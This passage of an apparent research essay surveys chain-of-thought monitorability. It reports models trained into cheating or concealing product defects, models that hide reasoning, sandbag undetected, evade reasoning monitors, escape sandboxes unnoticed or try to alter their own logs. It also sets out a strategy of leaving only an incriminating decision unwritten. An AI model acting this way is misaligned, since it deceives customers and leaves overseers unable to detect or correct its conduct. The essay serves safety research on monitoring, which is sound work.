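| Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Genuine solutions | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less often, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Without the constraint, the model cheated least but solved few problems.

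The last model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B for customer support. The researchers had damaged it by fine-tuning it on invented documents, with no further RL on its reasoning. It learned from these documents to conceal product defects. It also learned that a monitor might have it shut down for reasoning about concealing them. It then denied defects in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, up from 0.7% originally, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After the repair, it denied defects in 24.5% of these conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Undetected denials fell from about a third of conversations to under 2%, although the model still denied defects far more often than it had originally.

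### Whether a repaired property has survived

All three models lost monitorability once training pushed against it, as one would expect of an incidental property. They regained it only when researchers trained for it, so it would be odd to say it survived.

The damaged coding model could still turn an honest plan into correct code, but it had stopped writing honest plans. When Anwar and colleagues swapped reasoning between the damaged and repaired models, whichever model received the repaired model's reasoning showed the improvement. With refusal and backtracking, too, training changed when a model used directions it already had. Repair is probably easier when the model still has the ability than when it has to relearn it.

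The restored property may also be less trustworthy than the original. A base model's candid reasoning comes from imitating people, and nobody has optimised it against a score. The repair does train the model against a score, and with longer training the model could learn to raise it in ways that don't help a monitor. Anwar and colleagues have not yet tested whether the gains last through further training, so a developer might have to repeat the repair after every later stage.

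The method can also help when nobody has deliberately degraded the model. Applied to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it raised one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) from 60.5% to 70.2% on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests. A developer could therefore use it routinely, without first discovering that a penalty had leaked into the reasoning. The monitor would still need retesting each time, because on the coding tasks, using mutual information alone made it catch far more cheats but also raised its false alarms from about one honest attempt in 34 to one in five.

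## Newer frontier models that need less written reasoning

Anwar and colleagues could repair their damaged coding model because its code still depended on the plan it wrote first. A model that can do the work without a written plan gives a monitor much less to read, and this can happen even if nobody rewards or penalises the model's reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that the most dangerous tasks, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, are also hard ones that a model would have to think through in writing. The argument rests on the limit that a network's depth sets on silent calculation. For a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens of reasoning, the number of steps it can take in sequence is roughly

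$$\text{silent steps} \le L, \qquad \text{written steps} \le L \times T$$

A 100-layer model gets 100 steps in silence and up to 100,000 with a thousand tokens of reasoning.

Further training can't raise the first limit, on the number of steps a model can take without writing, unless developers also change the architecture. But a model that has memorised more results, or has learned to try several approaches in parallel in the same layers, can solve harder problems in the same 100 steps. The difficulty at which a model must write down its reasoning can therefore rise from one model to the next.

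Tests with hints fit this account. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated an earlier experiment on 11 models from six families. The rate at which models followed a hint without admitting it was well above the baseline for simple hints, but fell to near the baseline when using the hint took some computation.

### Two indirect measures

No-CoT capability is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning. To measure it, testers turn the reasoning off, make the model answer immediately, and see how hard a problem it can still solve. They often express difficulty as the time a skilled person would need. One common method, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced for software tasks, fits a curve to the results:

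$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to solve a problem, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as problems get harder, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the value of $t$ at which it succeeds half the time. A model can still solve some problems longer than its horizon. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, a model with a horizon of 6 minutes solves about 13% of 40-minute problems.

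Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning may contain. Testers give the model problems with such instructions and measure the share of its chains of thought that comply. A model with high no-CoT capability can leave its reasoning unwritten, and one that is also highly controllable can keep chosen things out of the reasoning it does write.

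### Poor control in the models of early 2026

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, March 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a set of 14,076 tasks built in collaboration with OpenAI. Each task pairs a problem from an established test with an instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, reason only in lower-case letters, or end every sentence of its reasoning with a given word.

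Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 2.7% of its chains of thought, compared with 61.9% of its final answers. Across 13 models, compliance in reasoning ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The models usually interpreted the instruction correctly. Their reasoning often included a remark that it was breaking the instruction, and the violations continued after that.

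Larger models had somewhat more control. Control fell with longer reasoning, harder problems and more RL. In a version of Olmo 3 7B trained by RL on mathematics, it dropped more than tenfold over the run. Control was also lower after reasoning training in four families of models.

Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its control by up to 4 percentage points. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that increased control, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

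Nobody knew why models had so little control over their written reasoning. Older Claude models had more control than newer ones, and one researcher guessed that this was because training had put pressure on the older models' reasoning, while the newer ones had gone through more RL. Control was also slightly higher on easy problems, perhaps because models can change their reasoning more freely when they don't need it. The result on easy problems came only from Claude models, but if it holds more widely, models that get better at solving problems without written reasoning should also gain control over what they write.

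Avoiding a word is very different from hiding a plot. One reader of the study suggested looking instead at SHADE-Arena, a test in which models try to complete a secret side task under monitoring. The success rate had risen from 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers replied that a model that can't avoid a single word is unlikely to manage the more complex control that a covert side task requires. That seems reasonable for long tasks, but less so for a model that only offers an innocent-sounding excuse for its actions. Models can write an excuse easily because it is ordinary prose, whereas thinking without a particular word is an unusual task.

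OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. It called the test an early warning and promised to report the scores for future models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### What changes the two measures over a model's lifecycle

OpenAI's lifecycle study, published on 10 November 2026, examined how pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data affect the two measures. Base models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architectural changes had the same effect. RL and model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought.

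The pretraining result makes sense because pretraining directly rewards calculation without written steps. People often leave the working out of what they write. If a web page contains "347 × 28 = 9,716", the model has to predict the digits of the answer in its forward passes, without writing anything down first. The same is true of the culprit's name at the end of a detective story. Getting better at such predictions lowers a model's perplexity a little, so developers who improve perplexity also improve no-CoT capability, even if they aren't aiming for it.

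draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, brings together further evidence that lower base-model perplexity goes with greater no-CoT capability after fine-tuning. The post asks every frontier laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has. Correlations like this can't fully separate perplexity from everything else that improves between generations of models, such as size and data, but all of those belong largely to pretraining too.

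The November and March results on RL can both be true, although the later one appears to reverse the earlier. The November claim is only that RL can increase control, and whether it does probably depends on what the run rewards. The Olmo run rewarded answers to mathematics problems, not following instructions about wording. RL on mathematics also tends to lengthen reasoning, and the March study found that longer chains are harder to control. A commercial run covers many more tasks, including some that require following detailed instructions, and this training may also help the model follow instructions about its reasoning. If the run also encourages short reasoning, the model has less text in which to break those instructions.

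Model-generated data could have a similar effect. The reasoning in text from earlier models is already tidy and follows a format, so a model trained on it may learn the control along with the style.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem without written reasoning may still write everything out, because models tend to reason in writing. The March study's instructions also came from users, while the worry is that a model will hide its reasoning for its own purposes. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that testing such a narrow set of instructions might overestimate or underestimate the relevant kind of control over written reasoning.

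*The First Few Tokens Matter* described it as an open question in October 2026 whether models with more control over their reasoning are harder to monitor in practice. It cites one study in which control predicted how well models obscured their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. The following month, *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) gave more direct evidence from a version of GPT-OSS-20B trained to control its reasoning. As its title says, such reasoning can reveal less even if nobody has trained the model to evade a monitor. However, the model was built for this purpose, and its compliance still fell as its reasoning got longer.

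### Astra and its missing reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and people outside the company soon noticed how little reasoning it wrote out. One of them, Boyd Kane, joked that it was very good at not thinking about the question and still getting the right answer. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who called the lack of insight into model reasoning "an even bigger deal" than an earlier incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face.

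Much of the argument was about architecture. The Information, a technology news site, reported that a new technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, had improved Astra's performance and might have made its thinking less transparent. The technique runs some layers more than once before the model produces a token. OpenAI disputed the report, telling Mills that Astra's thinking had not moved into a hidden layer. It also said that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones, but that this was unintended.

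Looping the whole stack of a 100-layer model twice would raise the limit on silent steps from 100 to 200, still far below the 100,000 steps that a thousand written tokens allow. So OpenAI may well be right that a small amount of looping makes little difference. But the step count understates the effect, because a loop passes back the whole vector, while a written token passes back only the choice of one word from the vocabulary. With enough looping, a model could reason at length in vectors, much as the small CODI models do.

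Several safety experts worried mainly that OpenAI's use of looping would make it normal, and that other companies would take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms much of what the critics had noticed. It reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra often wrote shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and more of its chains were empty or nearly empty.

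The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces many of the card's results in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Comparing chains of similar length matters because short chains give a model fewer chances to slip. Suppose a model has the same small chance of breaking the instruction at every token. Then the share of chains that comply is

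$$C(T) = e^{-T/s}$$

where $s$ is the average number of tokens between slips. For chains of about 1,000 tokens, the three scores correspond to a slip every 2,000 tokens for Astra, every 550 for Sol and every 250 for GPT-5.5. At Astra's rate, fewer than 1% of 10,000-token chains would comply throughout. Real slips surely cluster more than this, but the formula shows how quickly control can disappear in long reasoning. It also shows why the reported gap is, if anything, too small, as Mowshowitz points out: Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol for the same work, so in ordinary use it has less text to control.

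OpenAI tested three kinds of monitor on Astra. One saw only its reasoning, another saw only its actions and outputs, and the third saw everything. When Astra learned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote shorter reasoning, disproportionately when it was doing something bad, and this sometimes let it evade the monitor. When instructed to sandbag, it could deliberately do worse without being noticed, even by a monitor built to detect sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

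However, when Astra had to secretly solve an unrelated mathematics problem during another task, the monitor with access to everything always detected the extra work. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra can't conceal the reasoning it needs inside ordinary text about something else. In another test, which gave Astra a covert side task and a guide for doing it, Astra evaded the reasoning monitor up to roughly 10,000 tokens, after which its success fell rapidly. Avoiding any mention of a side task may be easier than following an arbitrary rule about wording, in which case controllability scores understate what a model can hide.

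Astra could make its reasoning less informative on request, but not more informative. If it had gained general control over its text, it should have been able to do both. A possible explanation is that Astra has no more access than a monitor does to the steps it carries out without writing them down.

OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that a model can write out useful reasoning without including anything incriminating, even if a monitor will read it. An agent trying to steal data could work out in its written reasoning how the backup system operates, which would look like ordinary diligence, and leave only the final decision to steal the data unwritten. So the tasks at risk are those whose incriminating part needs little reasoning, which is a much larger group than tasks that need little reasoning overall.

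OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* stresses that most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But the system card also reports a decline in its standard tests, where nobody asked Astra to hide anything. Some of the evidence that Astra behaves well comes from monitors that read its reasoning, so that evidence is weaker if Astra writes down less of its reasoning.

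According to Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI, monitors that see actions as well as reasoning still worked reliably in practice. That is reassuring about misbehaviour such as deleting files or logging in without authorisation, but less so about sandbagging, where the only visible action is a wrong answer.

### The UK's tests across models

The UK's AISI examined Astra before its release and found that the model's raw reasoning was more compressed than its predecessors' and sometimes harder to interpret. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from the interface that users see. A missing summary is a fault in the monitoring tool and doesn't show that the model failed to reason in words, but an outside monitor still can't see the reasoning.

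In December, Taylor and colleagues published AISI's results for a wider range of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a shorter account, explains that the institute wants monitors to stop an agent before it does harm, because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the main figures.

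Without written reasoning, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for any model tested earlier was about 6 minutes. In September, AISI had estimated Astra's figure at closer to 30 minutes, but warned that this might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training, and a model can recall a solution without working it out. Even if contamination had doubled the 40-minute figure, the corrected figure of 20 minutes would still be more than three times the earlier record.

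Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI measured this only when models were explicitly instructed to do it, and gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unreleased model that AISI calls Derwent did so in 32%. Mythos refused the task in 64% of all episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figure measures ability and doesn't reliably show what users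 would see. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

This loss differs from the others because the monitor never had access to any reasoning. If models get better at disguising actions while they write less, a developer can't count on monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning to make up for each other. But a model need not show both trends. OpenAI reports that monitors reading only actions worked better on Astra than on its predecessors.

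Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so a monitor that does well in tests may do worse in ordinary use. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but the attempts were plain in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to disguise, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse on its own.

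### Stronger pretraining or later optimisation

OpenAI attributes Astra's decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. Korbak said that neither direct pressure on the reasoning nor changes to the architecture had caused it, and the company points out that the decline accompanies the model's ability to work without written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the system card, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring reasoning "is progressively diminishing".

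Mowshowitz doubts that intelligence explains all of it. Based on the trend in earlier GPT models, he would have expected a model of Astra's general ability to have a silent horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, far below AISI's estimate. He also notes that the decline was concentrated in tests where a model might have something to hide, including those on destructive actions and health questions. A general gain in silent ability should appear on any task that doesn't require writing, whether or not the subject is sensitive.

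One cause he suspects is the pretraining data, which now contains many descriptions of laboratories reading their models' reasoning. A model could learn from these that people read its reasoning. The cause would then lie in pretraining but have little to do with intelligence, and developers could address it by filtering the text. The evidence that control predicts obfuscation after training on documents about monitoring makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that it happened to Astra.

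The two measures probably have different main causes. No-CoT capability seems to come mostly from pretraining, with some help from architecture. Control over the reasoning depends more on later training, and in Astra's case it increased over the course of training. Model-generated data makes the effects of the two stages harder to separate, since developers can use it in either. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that RL at frontier scale did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, which also suggests that RL alone does not explain the newer losses.

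Later training explains R1-Zero's mixed languages and the coding models that learned to cheat silently. But if pretraining is responsible for much of the decline, a model can be harder to monitor before anyone fine-tunes it, because a better base model needs to write down less of its reasoning. A developer could compare such a model before and after RL, find no loss of monitorability, and still release a model that is harder to monitor than the last one. Korbak and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers go back to an earlier version of a model when monitorability falls, but in this case that would mean going back to a weaker base model.
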